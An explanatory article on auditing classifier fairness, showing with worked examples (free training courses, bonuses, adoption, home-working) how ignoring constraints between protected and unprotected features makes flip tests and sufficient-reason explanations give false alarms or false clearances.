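# How ignoring constraints between protected and unprotected features can reverse a fairness verdict

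## What does it mean for a decision to depend on a protected feature?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns a decision. The features might be an applicant's exam result, grades and hometown, and the decision "admit" or "reject". A person can write the function as a few rules, or a machine-learning program can fit it to past cases. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such decisions treat people justly. For legal or ethical reasons, a common requirement is that a decision should not depend on certain features, such as sex or race. These are the protected features, and all the others are unprotected.

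The usual way to check whether a decision depends on a protected feature is to change that feature, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes. But features often have constraints, which are rules stating that some combinations of values cannot occur, so the changed features may describe a person who could not exist. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, showed that an auditor who ignores constraints can judge a fair decision unfair or an unfair one fair.

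Some constraints come from the way a data set stores its values. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a program that needs the month in yes/no form. Such a program will often use twelve columns, one per month, with exactly one of them true. The columns allow 4,096 combinations, of which only 12 can occur. Changing any single column of a real record leaves it with either two months or none. Other constraints are facts about the world. Gorji and Rubin also note that in medical data, anyone who is pregnant is a woman, so nobody fits the description "pregnant, not a woman". Cooper and Bousdira add the example of maternity leave, which only someone with a job can take.

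### The flip test

A decision passes the flip test if changing one or more of the person's protected features, while keeping the unprotected ones fixed, never alters it. If some change does alter the decision, the changed input is a witness, and one witness is enough to prove that the decision fails the test. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a software-testing tool around this idea, which they call causal discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if it fails the flip test.

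The words "one or more" matter because changing protected features one at a time can miss a decision's dependence on them. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are both protected. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. If only his sex or only his hometown changes, he is still admitted, because the other feature is enough to meet the rule. If both change, he is rejected.

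A classifier whose decisions all pass the flip test satisfies fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines this roughly as not giving the classifier the protected features, whereas the flip test checks whether changing them changes the decision. The two differ because a formula can mention a feature that has no effect on its result. For example, "rich hometown and good grades, or no rich hometown and good grades" is equivalent to "good grades". Under either definition, a well-known weakness is that an unprotected feature can stand in for a protected one. Location can reveal a good deal about race, so a classifier that uses it may pass while still sorting people by race to some extent. Cooper and Bousdira treat constraints as the special case of such correlations in which the features are logically linked, and they argue for understanding that case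 before addressing the general one.

The flip test checks what one person's decision depends on, so passing it implies nothing about how outcome rates compare between groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines one such comparison, statistical parity, which holds when the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Decisions can satisfy statistical parity and still be hard to defend individually. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to 30% of applicants of each of two races, choosing at random within one race and choosing the biggest savers in the other. The rates match, but race plainly affects how the bank handles an application. Conversely, a rule that uses only income and savings passes the flip test for age, yet it will lend to a larger share of older applicants if they are richer on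 average. Adding more group measures does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when two groups' data differ, satisfying any finite list of such comparisons still leaves some other comparison that fails.

### Sufficient reasons

Another way to find out what a decision depends on is to look for facts about the person that were enough to settle it. A sufficient reason is a set of the person's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, but no longer does so if any value is removed from the set. One decision can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes. Cooper and Bousdira use another common name for them, abductive explanations.

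Darwiche and Hirth work through a college-admission classifier with five yes/no features: passed the entrance exam (E), first-time applicant (F), good grades (G), work experience (W) and rich hometown (R). Only R is protected. The rule is

admit = (E and ((F and (G or W)) or (not F and R))) or (G and R and W).

An applicant who passed the exam gets in on a first application if they have good grades or work experience, and on a later application if they come from a rich hometown. An applicant with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown gets in whether or not they passed the exam.

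Scott passed the exam, has applied before, and has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. He gets in. To find a sufficient reason by hand, start with all five of his values and try to delete them one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the remaining values still guarantee admission. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe this deletion procedure. It goes like this for Scott:

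1. Delete "passed the exam". Good grades, work experience and a rich hometown still guarantee admission, so the deletion stands.
2. Delete "has applied before". The same three values still suffice.
3. Try to delete "good grades". Someone with work experience and a rich hometown who failed the exam and has poor grades does not get in, so this value has to stay.
4. Try "work experience" and then "rich hometown". Each deletion lets in a possible rejection, so both stay.

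The result is {G, W, R}, but a different order of deletion can give a different result. If we delete work experience first and then grades, the procedure ends at {E, not F, R}, which means that Scott passed the exam, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. Scott has four sufficient reasons in total, and the table lists them with those of two other applicants from the same example.

| Applicant | E | F | G | W | R | Sufficient reasons for admission | Decision if R changes |
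|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {E, not F, R}, {G, W, R} | reject |
| Robin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {G, W, R} | admit |
| April | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} | admit |

Scott fails the flip test because the rule rejects an applicant just like him but without the rich hometown. Robin and April differ only in hometown and both get in, so each passes. The reasons for the decisions match the test results, with R appearing in all of Scott's, three of Robin's five, and neither of April's two.

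### Why the two tests agree when every input is possible

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.

To prove this, first suppose a decision has a sufficient reason with no protected feature in it. Changing only protected features leaves the values in that reason unchanged, and those values guarantee the decision, so the decision cannot change and there is no witness. Now suppose there is no witness. Then everyone who shares this person's unprotected values gets the same decision, so those values together guarantee it. We can remove values from that set one at a time, as with Scott, until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee. The remaining values form a sufficient reason, which contains no protected feature because the original set had none.

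Under the theorem, a decision is biased if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature, even if the feature differs from one reason to another. The decision on Bob has two sufficient reasons: he has good grades and is male, and he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Each reason contains a different protected feature, so the decision is biased.

Robin's admission is unbiased, but some of the reasons for it include R, and Darwiche and Hirth show that this is enough to prove the classifier biased against or in favour of some applicant. One of her reasons is {E, G, R}. No feature can be removed from it, so passing the exam with good grades is not enough for admission, and the rule must reject some applicant who has both. That applicant cannot have a rich hometown, because {E, G, R} would then guarantee admission. An otherwise identical applicant with a rich hometown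 would be admitted. Scott and his witness are such a pair. Changing R alters the decision for 6 of the 16 settings of the other four features, so 12 of the 32 possible inputs fail the flip test.

### When some inputs cannot occur

These definitions assume that each of the 32 combinations of features describes a possible applicant. That assumption is probably harmless for exam results and hometowns, but it is false when the features include pregnancy and sex, so the definitions need correcting.

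A feasible input is a combination of feature values that satisfies every constraint, and any other combination is an impossible input. A trained classifier will usually return an output for impossible inputs too, since most learning methods produce a formula that is defined everywhere. Gorji and Rubin argue that these outputs should be ignored when explaining decisions, so two classifiers that agree on every feasible input should have the same reasons for their decisions. A sufficient reason under constraints therefore has to guarantee the decision over feasible inputs only. Likewise, the constrained flip test compares only feasible inputs.

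A constraint here excludes only combinations that no customer could ever have. If pregnancy implies being a woman in a data set, it is hard to see whom a decision about a pregnant man would harm. Galhotra and colleagues warn that restricting a test to real-world inputs can hide discrimination, which could be an argument for leaving the impossible inputs in. They have a point where "real-world" means the customers a bank happens to have, because a bank with no customers over seventy could still be running software that mistreats them. The warning also applies if the supposed constraint is false.

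Restricting attention to feasible inputs creates a new problem, an excess of reasons. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that returns "yes" for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" each guarantee the answer, but the second is redundant because everyone it applies to is a woman. With more features, the number of redundant reasons can grow very large. In another of their examples, the decision copies one feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least a given number of the others are true. With twenty other features and a threshold of ten, a person for whom every feature is true has 184,756 sufficient reasons made of ten other features each, plus the copied feature itself, which is the only reason that describes what the classifier does.

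Their remedy is to compare the coverage of the reasons. The coverage of an explanation is the set of feasible inputs that share the feature values it names. In the first example, "is a woman" covers all women and "is pregnant" covers only some of them, so the comparison discards the pregnancy reason. In the second, it discards all 184,756 reasons. Cooper and Bousdira base their account of fairness on the reasons that remain, called PI-explanations (short for prime-implicant explanations). A PI-explanation is a sufficient reason whose coverage is not strictly contained in that of another sufficient reason. If two reasons have exactly the same coverage, neither rules out the other. Older papers use "PI-explanation" for any sufficient reason, and the two notions coincide when there are no constraints. Gorji and Rubin considered the coverage requirement but left it out because it can discard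 shorter reasons, so papers differ in which explanations they count.

### A two-feature example

Cooper and Bousdira illustrate the definition with a classifier on two yes/no features, a and b, that returns 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. The constraint is "if a then b".

| a | b | Value of "a and b" | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
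| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Without the constraint, the decision 0 for the input (0, 0) has two sufficient reasons, a = 0 and b = 0, since either alone makes "a and b" false. The reason a = 0 covers the first two rows, and b = 0 covers the first and third. Neither set contains the other, so both reasons are PI-explanations. The constraint removes the third row, so b = 0 now covers only (0, 0), while a = 0 still covers (0, 0) and (0, 1). Both are still sufficient, but a = 0 covers every row that b = 0 does and one more, so it is the only PI-explanation left. This fits the classifier's behavior, since its output equals the value of a on all three feasible rows.

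Cooper and Bousdira call a PI-explanation fair if it contains no protected feature. A decision is existentially fair if at least one of its PI-explanations is fair, universally fair if all of them are, and unfair if none is. Measured against these definitions over feasible inputs, an audit can raise a false alarm by judging a fair decision unfair, or give a false clearance by judging an unfair decision fair.

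The four-row table contains examples of both errors. Suppose a is the protected feature and the input is (0, 0). An auditor who ignores the constraint finds the reason b = 0, which doesn't include a, and clears the decision. The flip test also clears it, because changing a leads to the impossible row (1, 0), where the formula still gives 0. But over feasible inputs, the only PI-explanation is a = 0, which involves the protected feature, so this is a false clearance.

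Now let b be the protected feature instead, and take the decision 1 for (1, 1). If all four rows count, the only sufficient reason is a = 1 together with b = 1, which includes the protected feature. Changing b turns the output to 0, so the decision fails the flip test. But the witness is again (1, 0), which cannot occur. Among the feasible rows, a = 1 alone guarantees the decision, so the flip test wrongly indicated that the decision depends on b.

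## How can ignoring a constraint make a fair decision look unfair?

Cooper and Bousdira give a more concrete example with the same logical form. Let a mean "not employed" and b mean "not on maternity leave". Under the classifier "a and b", people can take a certain training course for free if they are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Maternity leave is the only protected feature. The constraint "if a then b" means that someone without a job cannot be on maternity leave.

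### The training course

The table lists the four inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It also gives the output of a shorter rule, "not employed", for comparison.

| Employed (e) | On maternity leave (m) | "Not employed and not on leave" | "Not employed" | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

An applicant at (0, 0) gets the free course. Suppose an auditor counts all four rows. If the auditor deletes m, the remaining value e = 0 fits the top two rows. If the auditor deletes e instead, m = 0 fits the first and third rows. The rule gives different outputs within each pair, so neither value can be deleted. The only explanation is therefore {e, m}, which contains the protected feature. The flip test gives the same result. Its witness is an unemployed person on maternity leave, who differs from the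 applicant only in m and does not qualify.

The constraint removes the second row, since nobody can be in it. The applicant's row is then the only one with e = 0, so that value guarantees the free course by itself and the value of m is not needed. The value of e is still needed, because someone who has a job and is not on leave does not qualify. The only explanation is therefore {e}, and the decision is universally fair. This result does not depend on coverage, because {e, m} is ruled out for containing an unneeded value. Gorji and Rubin's definition, which has no coverage requirement, would therefore give the same verdict.

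Ignoring the constraint can also make the explanation of a refusal look unfair. A woman on maternity leave from her job, at (1, 1), does not qualify. Over all four rows, e = 1 and m = 1 each guarantee refusal, and neither covers every case that the other does, so both are PI-explanations. The second attributes her refusal to maternity leave. An auditor who wants every explanation to be fair would object, although her colleagues who are not on leave don't qualify either. Over the feasible rows, m = 1 covers only her case and e = 1 covers both employed cases, so {e} is the only PI-explanation.

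### Separate columns for male and female

The constraint in the course example links a protected feature to an unprotected one. A false alarm can also come from the way a data set stores a protected feature. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an employer that pays a bonus to staff who meet their goals. The data have one column for "male" and another for "female", both protected, and for simplicity every employee is one or the other but not both. A learning program might produce this formula:

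bonus = (male and met goals) or (female and met goals).

Nobody who misses their goals gets a bonus. For employees who meet them, the outputs are as follows.

| Male | Female | Bonus if goals met | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If an auditor ignores the constraint, the only explanation for a man's bonus is that he is male and met his goals. Changing "male" to 0 while "female" stays at 0 produces an employee who is neither and gets no bonus. A woman's bonus fails the test because of the same hypothetical employee. So every bonus the employer pays looks biased, even though a man and a woman with the same results always get the same decision. For inputs that satisfy the constraint, the formula is equivalent to "met goals", and {met goals} is the only explanation for any decision.

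A single impossible input can make fair decisions look unfair for everyone who shares its unprotected values. In a variant by Cooper and Bousdira, the employer pays a bonus to anyone who met their goals and is either female or not pregnant. The second condition excludes nobody, because only a pregnant man would fail it and that combination is impossible. But sex and pregnancy are both protected, so an auditor who changes them freely will find that anyone who earned a bonus would have lost it as a pregnant man, and will wrongly conclude that the decision was unfair.

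Encodings with more columns create many more opportunities for this mistake. Suppose a data set stores race in six yes/no columns, exactly one of which is true for each person. Changing only those columns produces 63 altered versions of each record, but just 5 describe a possible person.

A constraint between two unprotected features can cause a milder false alarm. In another example from Cooper and Bousdira, people must provide a medical certificate if they are on sick leave and are either female or employed. Only employed people can be on sick leave, so the rule applies to everyone on sick leave. For an employed woman on sick leave, an auditor who ignores the constraint finds two explanations, {on sick leave, employed} and {on sick leave, female}. The decision passes the flip test, since a man in her position would need a certificate too, but it does not look universally fair because one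 explanation includes her sex. The decision is universally fair over the feasible inputs, where {on sick leave} is the only explanation.

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mistake with a model trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One record described a married man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner. Changing his sex to female but leaving his relationship as "husband" moved the prediction from above $50,000 to below it. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well moved it back above $50,000. The flip test would not make this correction, because it holds unprotected columns such as relationship fixed.

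Developers of fairness-testing tools know about the problem. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists unrealistic comparisons as a source of false positives in its method, and suggests adding constraints such as a minimum age for married people. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes a tool that tries every combination of protected values and uses rules of thumb to avoid cases such as a female husband.

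### Two rules that treat everyone the same

The long rule for the free course, "not employed and not on maternity leave", and the short rule, "not employed", give different outputs only for an unemployed person on maternity leave. The constraint rules out such a person, so every applicant gets the same decision under both rules. Yet an auditor who counts all four rows, including the impossible one, will find the long rule unfair and the short rule fair.

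The two rules differ only on the impossible row, so the difference in verdict must come from that row. The auditor is judging an output that no person will ever receive. The town with the long rule could pass the next audit by dropping the maternity-leave condition, and every applicant would get the same answer as before. If fairness is about how decisions treat people, the two rules must get the same verdict.

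They do get the same verdict if reasons may not depend on outputs at impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin impose this requirement by treating the classifier's output at those inputs as undefined. The idea comes from circuit design. Since the 1950s, engineers have simplified circuit formulas by choosing convenient outputs for inputs that don't matter, known as "don't-cares".

Software that looks for reasons may still need an output for each impossible input, and a poor choice can make a fair decision look unfair again. Gorji and Rubin prove that one way to get the right reasons for an acceptance is to count every impossible input as an acceptance too. In the course example, this changes the 0 in the second row to 1, which turns the long rule into the short one. Rejecting all impossible inputs tends to make the reasons longer. For example, if the bonus formula also rejected employees recorded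 as both male and female, the explanation for a man's bonus would grow from {male, met goals} to {male, not female, met goals}.

A trained model's outputs at impossible inputs are largely accidental, because no training example shows what they should be. Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that models can fit the same data and do about equally well on test cases, yet disagree on inputs far from the data. An employer could therefore retrain its bonus model without changing anyone's bonus and get the opposite verdict from an auditor who counts impossible inputs.

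Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a similar principle for explanations that score the importance of each feature. They argue that an explanation of a decision on realistic data should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic data. A fairness audit, however, should not exclude every input that is unlike the data, because some of those inputs describe people who have not applied yet but could. The argument from the two rules applies only to inputs that cannot occur.

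### When do outputs at impossible inputs matter?

One could reply that the output for an unemployed person on maternity leave is still a fact about the long rule. The rule has a condition about maternity leave, and would exclude such a person if one existed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend a related view about Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. One way of calculating these values ignores the dependencies between features, so it evaluates the model on impossible combinations. The alternative accounts for the dependencies, but it can credit a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or to learn about the world.

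They tested this with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by both methods, then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by the method that breaks the links between them. This is good evidence that this method is better at finding the features a model uses, although the test favours it somewhat, since setting features to their averages also ignores the links. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that the method is unreliable even for this purpose when the model is a neural network, because it relies on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data, where those outputs may be erratic.

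Even if the method works well, knowing which features a formula uses is not enough to tell whether it is fair. The bonus formula uses both "male" and "female", but neither affects an employee's bonus. The information can still be useful to a developer. Freiesleben and König accept that testing a model far from its data can help with debugging and checking robustness, but argue that most uses of explanations concern cases the model is at least supposed to handle. A developer who finds a maternity-leave condition in the rule for a free course has good reason to ask why it is there, and to remove it before anyone reuses the rule in another setting.

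The reply is stronger when a supposedly impossible person can appear in real data. scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes an encoder that converts a category into separate yes/no columns. By default, the encoder raises an error for any category that was not in the training data, but a developer can set it to ignore unknown categories and fill all the columns with zeros. Suppose the employer uses this setting and a clerk enters someone's sex as "X", or misspells it. The model receives a record marked neither male nor female, and the bonus formula denies that person a bonus they have earned. Because this input can occur in the system, the witness is genuine and the alarm is correct.

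Changes in the law can also make an impossible input possible. If unemployed people could take maternity leave, the long rule would deny some of them a free course because of the leave. The constraint may already be doubtful in some countries. A French parliamentary answer published by the Assemblée nationale describes maternity leave for women who had been drawing unemployment benefit. The auditor can usefully warn the town about what its rule would do under a different law, but that effect is not evidence that today's decisions are unfair. If the law changes, the auditor should drop the constraint and repeat the audit over all four rows. The only explanation for accepting the applicant at (0, 0) would then be {e, m}, and the decision would be unfair.

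## How can ignoring a constraint make an unfair decision look fair?

In the training-course and bonus examples, a formula's output at an impossible input made fair decisions look unfair. Such an output can also hide that a decision depends on a protected feature. Cooper and Bousdira give one example in which the auditor wrongly clears some of a classifier's decisions and another in which the auditor wrongly clears the whole classifier.

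### The adoption agency

An agency must decide whether a couple may adopt a particular child. It uses three yes/no features:

- s1: the child and the first parent are of the same race
- s2: the child and the second parent are of the same race
- s: the two parents are of the same race

Cooper and Bousdira assume that the agency may legitimately favour parents of the child's own race. They protect s, however, because a decision that uses it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. If everyone has exactly one race, which leaves out mixed-race children, then any two of these features being true makes the third true as well. The agency's rule is

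accept = (s1 and s2) or (not s1 and not s2 and s).

So it accepts a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither parent but the parents match each other.

| s1 | s2 | s | Rule | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
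| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

On the five feasible rows, the formula's output equals s, so the agency accepts every same-race couple and refuses every mixed-race couple. On the three impossible rows, the output is the opposite of s.

The agency accepts the couple at (1, 1, 1), who are of the same race as each other and as the child. If an auditor counts all eight rows, s1 = 1 and s2 = 1 together guarantee acceptance, because the rule accepts both rows that contain them, the last two. Neither value is enough alone, because the rule refuses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Nor can s replace either value, because the rule also refuses (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The only explanation is therefore {s1, s2}, which attributes the acceptance to the child's match with both parents, so the decision looks universally fair. It also passes the flip test, because changing s gives (1, 1, 0), which the rule accepts.

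But (1, 1, 0) is impossible, because a child can't be the same race as two people whose races differ. Among the feasible rows, s = 1 alone guarantees acceptance. Together, s1 = 1 and s2 = 1 still guarantee it too, but they cover only (1, 1, 1), whereas s = 1 also covers (0, 0, 1). The only PI-explanation is therefore {s}, so the decision is unfair and the auditor was wrong to clear it.

That couple benefited from the rule, but the auditor would make the same mistake about couples who were refused. One example is a mixed-race couple at (1, 0, 0), where the child matches only the first parent. Over all eight rows, s1 = 1 and s2 = 0 guarantee refusal, so the auditor finds an explanation that doesn't include s. The refusal also passes the flip test, because the rule also refuses the impossible (1, 0, 1). Over the feasible rows, s = 0 guarantees refusal and covers all three kinds of mixed-race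 couple, so {s} is again the only PI-explanation. The same is true of (0, 1, 0). In total, the auditor wrongly clears three of the five feasible decisions.

A flip test of the whole classifier would still reveal that the rule is unfair, though. The inputs (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are both feasible, differ only in s and get different decisions, so the test finds this pair whether or not the auditor knows about the constraint. An auditor is more likely to miss the unfairness when looking at one decision at a time, for example in an appeal. An auditor who ignored the constraint would tell the couple at (1, 0, 0) that their refusal did not depend on their being a mixed-race couple.

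An attentive auditor might still suspect bias in that case, because over all eight rows the refusal has a second explanation, {s2, s}, which includes the protected feature s. Darwiche and Hirth showed that one such explanation is enough to prove that the classifier is biased. The acceptance at (1, 1, 1) gives the auditor no such evidence, since its only explanation is {s1, s2}.

### A home-working rule that never mentions sex

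The second example has no pair like (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) to give the rule away. A company decides which employees may work from home. It knows whether each employee is female, works part-time, recently took parental leave before a birth, and recently took parental leave after one. Only sex is protected. The rule is

allow = (before or after) and not (part-time and before and after).

Anyone who recently took parental leave may work from home, except part-time employees who took it both before and after the birth. The company's leave policy imposes two constraints. Women who give birth must take leave both before and after, so each woman has taken both periods or neither. Part-time men cannot take both. These constraints leave 11 of the 16 feature combinations feasible.

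| Employee | No leave | Leave before or after, but not both | Leave before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time woman | refuse | cannot occur | allow |
| Part-time woman | refuse | cannot occur | refuse |
| Full-time man | refuse | allow | allow |
| Part-time man | refuse | allow | cannot occur |

The company allows working from home for every part-time man who took leave, but for no part-time woman. Among part-time employees who took leave, the decision therefore depends entirely on sex.

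An auditor who ignores the constraints cannot discover this. The formula does not contain sex, so changing an employee's sex never changes the output. No explanation over the 16 inputs can include sex, because the other features in the explanation would still guarantee the output without it. The classifier therefore appears universally fair. For a part-time woman who took both periods of leave, the auditor's only explanation is {part-time, before, after}. The flip test compares her with a part-time man who took both periods. The formula would refuse him too, but under the leave policy no such man exists.

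Over the feasible inputs, {female, part-time} guarantees her refusal. It covers part-time women who took no leave and those who took both periods, and the company refuses both groups. Neither value is enough alone, since among people who took leave, the company allows full-time women and part-time men. The auditor's explanation still guarantees the refusal, but it covers only the part-time women who took both periods. The only PI-explanation is therefore {female, part-time}, and the decision is unfair.

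For a part-time man who took leave only before the birth, the values "male" and "took leave before" guarantee that he may work from home. They cover him, full-time men with the same leave record and full-time men who took both periods. Neither value is enough alone, because the company refuses men who took no leave and part-time women who took leave before the birth. His only other sufficient reason is that he took leave before the birth and not after, but this covers only two of those three groups. So the only PI-explanation is {male, before}, which also includes the protected feature. Checking all 11 feasible inputs the same way reveals one more unfair decision, for part-time men who took leave only after the birth.

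Full-time employees who took two periods of leave are allowed to work from home, and a part-time woman who gives birth cannot choose to take only one. Both facts count against the company if it replies that it refused the woman for taking two periods.

Cooper and Bousdira show that, for every feasible employee, the rule is equivalent to

allow = (before or after) and not (part-time and female).

An auditor who ignores the constraints would fail this version, although it gives every employee the same answer as the original. A company that wanted to exclude part-time women could therefore use the original formula and pass the audit. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove more generally that whenever constraints allow some feature to reveal a protected one, there are two rules that agree on every real person, yet one fails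 the ordinary flip test and the other passes.

### How several features can stand in for a protected one

In the home-working example, combinations of unprotected features can reveal an employee's sex, although no single one does. Men and women both work part-time, and both take leave before and after births. But an employee who took only one period of leave must be a man, and a part-time employee who took both periods must be a woman. The formula can therefore separate part-time men from part-time women without using the column for sex.

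The adoption rule works in a similar way. Knowing whether the child matches one parent does not determine whether the parents match each other. Knowing whether the child matches each parent does determine it in three of the five feasible cases, and these are the three decisions that the auditor wrongly clears. When the child matches neither parent, the parents may or may not match, so the rule has to use s itself, and the flip test detects this.

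In both examples, a constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. Cooper and Bousdira prove that without such a link, ignoring constraints cannot make an unfair decision look existentially fair. Suppose a decision has an explanation with no protected feature when we count all inputs, even impossible ones. The person's unprotected values then guarantee the decision, and they still do after we remove the impossible inputs. A reason that includes a protected feature could displace them only if it covered everyone who shares those unprotected values. But if no constraint links the two kinds of feature, these people have every feasible combination of protected values. Any protected values in the reason would therefore have to be ones that everyone has, so the reason would not need them.

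Ignoring a constraint that involves only unprotected features can still hide an unfair explanation when a fair one exists. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a rule accepts anyone with one spouse and any man with none. Since nobody can have more than one spouse, the rule accepts every man. A married man's acceptance therefore has two PI-explanations, {male} and {one spouse}, so it is existentially but not universally fair. An auditor who ignores this constraint rules out {male}, because the rule would reject a man with two spouses. The auditor finds only {one spouse} and declares the decision universally fair.

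Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, use the term "complex proxy" for several features that together stand in for a protected one. They imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Its former pupils include men and women, but those above a certain age are all men. They point out that the usual measures of association are less likely to find such combinations because they compare two variables at a time. They suggest training a model to predict the protected feature from several others at once.

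The adoption example shows how little a feature-by-feature check may find. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for lenders that flags a feature if, among people with some value of it, a group's share reaches a threshold. The threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all records and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. Suppose the five feasible adoption cases are equally common, so that 40% of couples are same-race. With B = 19, a value Sharma uses as an illustration, the threshold is about 93%. Among couples whose child matches the first parent, only half are same-race, so the test does not flag s1, and s2 gives the same result. Yet every couple whose child matches both parents is same-race. Sharma designed the test for single features, so this is a limit of its scope rather than an error.

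Features that are only correlated with a protected feature can also reveal it in combination. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 fictional résumés without names and made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups in Singapore. They asked language models to guess each candidate's gender, and the models scored between 0.911 and 0.980 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell when the researchers removed the hobbies and activities. The models also tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The researchers chose the added details to be recognisable, so the scores probably overstate how easily a model could guess gender from an ordinary anonymised résumé.

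*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to reveal a protected feature from its use for that purpose. In the home-working example, a full-time man who took leave only after the birth has a leave record that no woman can have, so the record can reveal his sex. But the company allows all full-time employees who took leave to work from home, so {full-time, after} explains its decision without using his sex. The decision about a part-time man with the same leave record has no such explanation.

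A combination of features can also exclude a whole group without making any decision unfair by the PI-explanation standard. Suppose an employer interviews only people who attended the former boys' school and are old enough to have gone there when it admitted only boys. Every interviewee is a man, but being a man doesn't guarantee an interview. The only explanation is {attended, old enough}, which contains no protected feature. Weerts and colleagues still regard such a requirement as inherently discriminatory.

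Sonna and Grastien propose a definition that also counts an explanation as biased if everyone it applies to has the same value of the protected feature. The home-working rule is biased under this definition, because {part-time, before, after} applies only to women. In their example from a German credit data set, no single woman had borrowed money to buy a car, so an explanation that includes "single" and "car loan" applies only to men. This pattern need not hold in other data, since single women can borrow money for cars. But under their definition, even a rule that offers prenatal check-ups to pregnant employees would count as biased.

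In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for the stand-in inside the formula by splitting a program into intermediate calculations and checking whether any of them matches the protected feature and affects the output. The strict version of their definition requires a perfect match, so it would miss the home-working rule. A full-time man and a full-time woman who took no leave have the same values for everything in the formula, so no part of it can match sex across the whole workforce. A looser version accepts imperfect matches above a chosen threshold. Both versions depend on how the program is written, so two formulas that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues accept this because they prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four requirements they consider natural.

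## Is it enough to remove the impossible cases and repeat the flip test?

An auditor who knows the constraints can try to fix these errors by deleting the impossible inputs and running the flip test on the rest. This constrained flip test eliminates false alarms. If a decision fails it, some possible person with the same unprotected values gets a different decision, so every explanation must include a protected feature. But an unfair decision can still pass the test.

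### A woman with no male counterpart

Cooper and Bousdira imagine a country where only women may take three months' parental leave. A company there records each employee's sex and whether they have taken the leave, and only sex is protected. Suppose the company pays a bonus to every man and no woman.

| Female | Took three months' leave | Bonus | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
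| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

If a woman has taken the three months' leave, changing her sex produces a man who has taken it, and no such man can exist. There is then nobody to compare her with, so the test finds no witness and the decision passes. Yet being female guarantees refusal for every woman in the company. Having taken the leave also guarantees refusal, but it applies to only some of those women. The only PI-explanation is therefore {female}, which means the constrained flip test wrongly clears the decision.

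An auditor who forgot the constraint would have got this case right, but only because the company's formula happens to pay a bonus to the impossible man. The rule "male and has not taken the leave" gives the same answer as the formula for every employee, but with that rule the ordinary flip test would also clear the decision.

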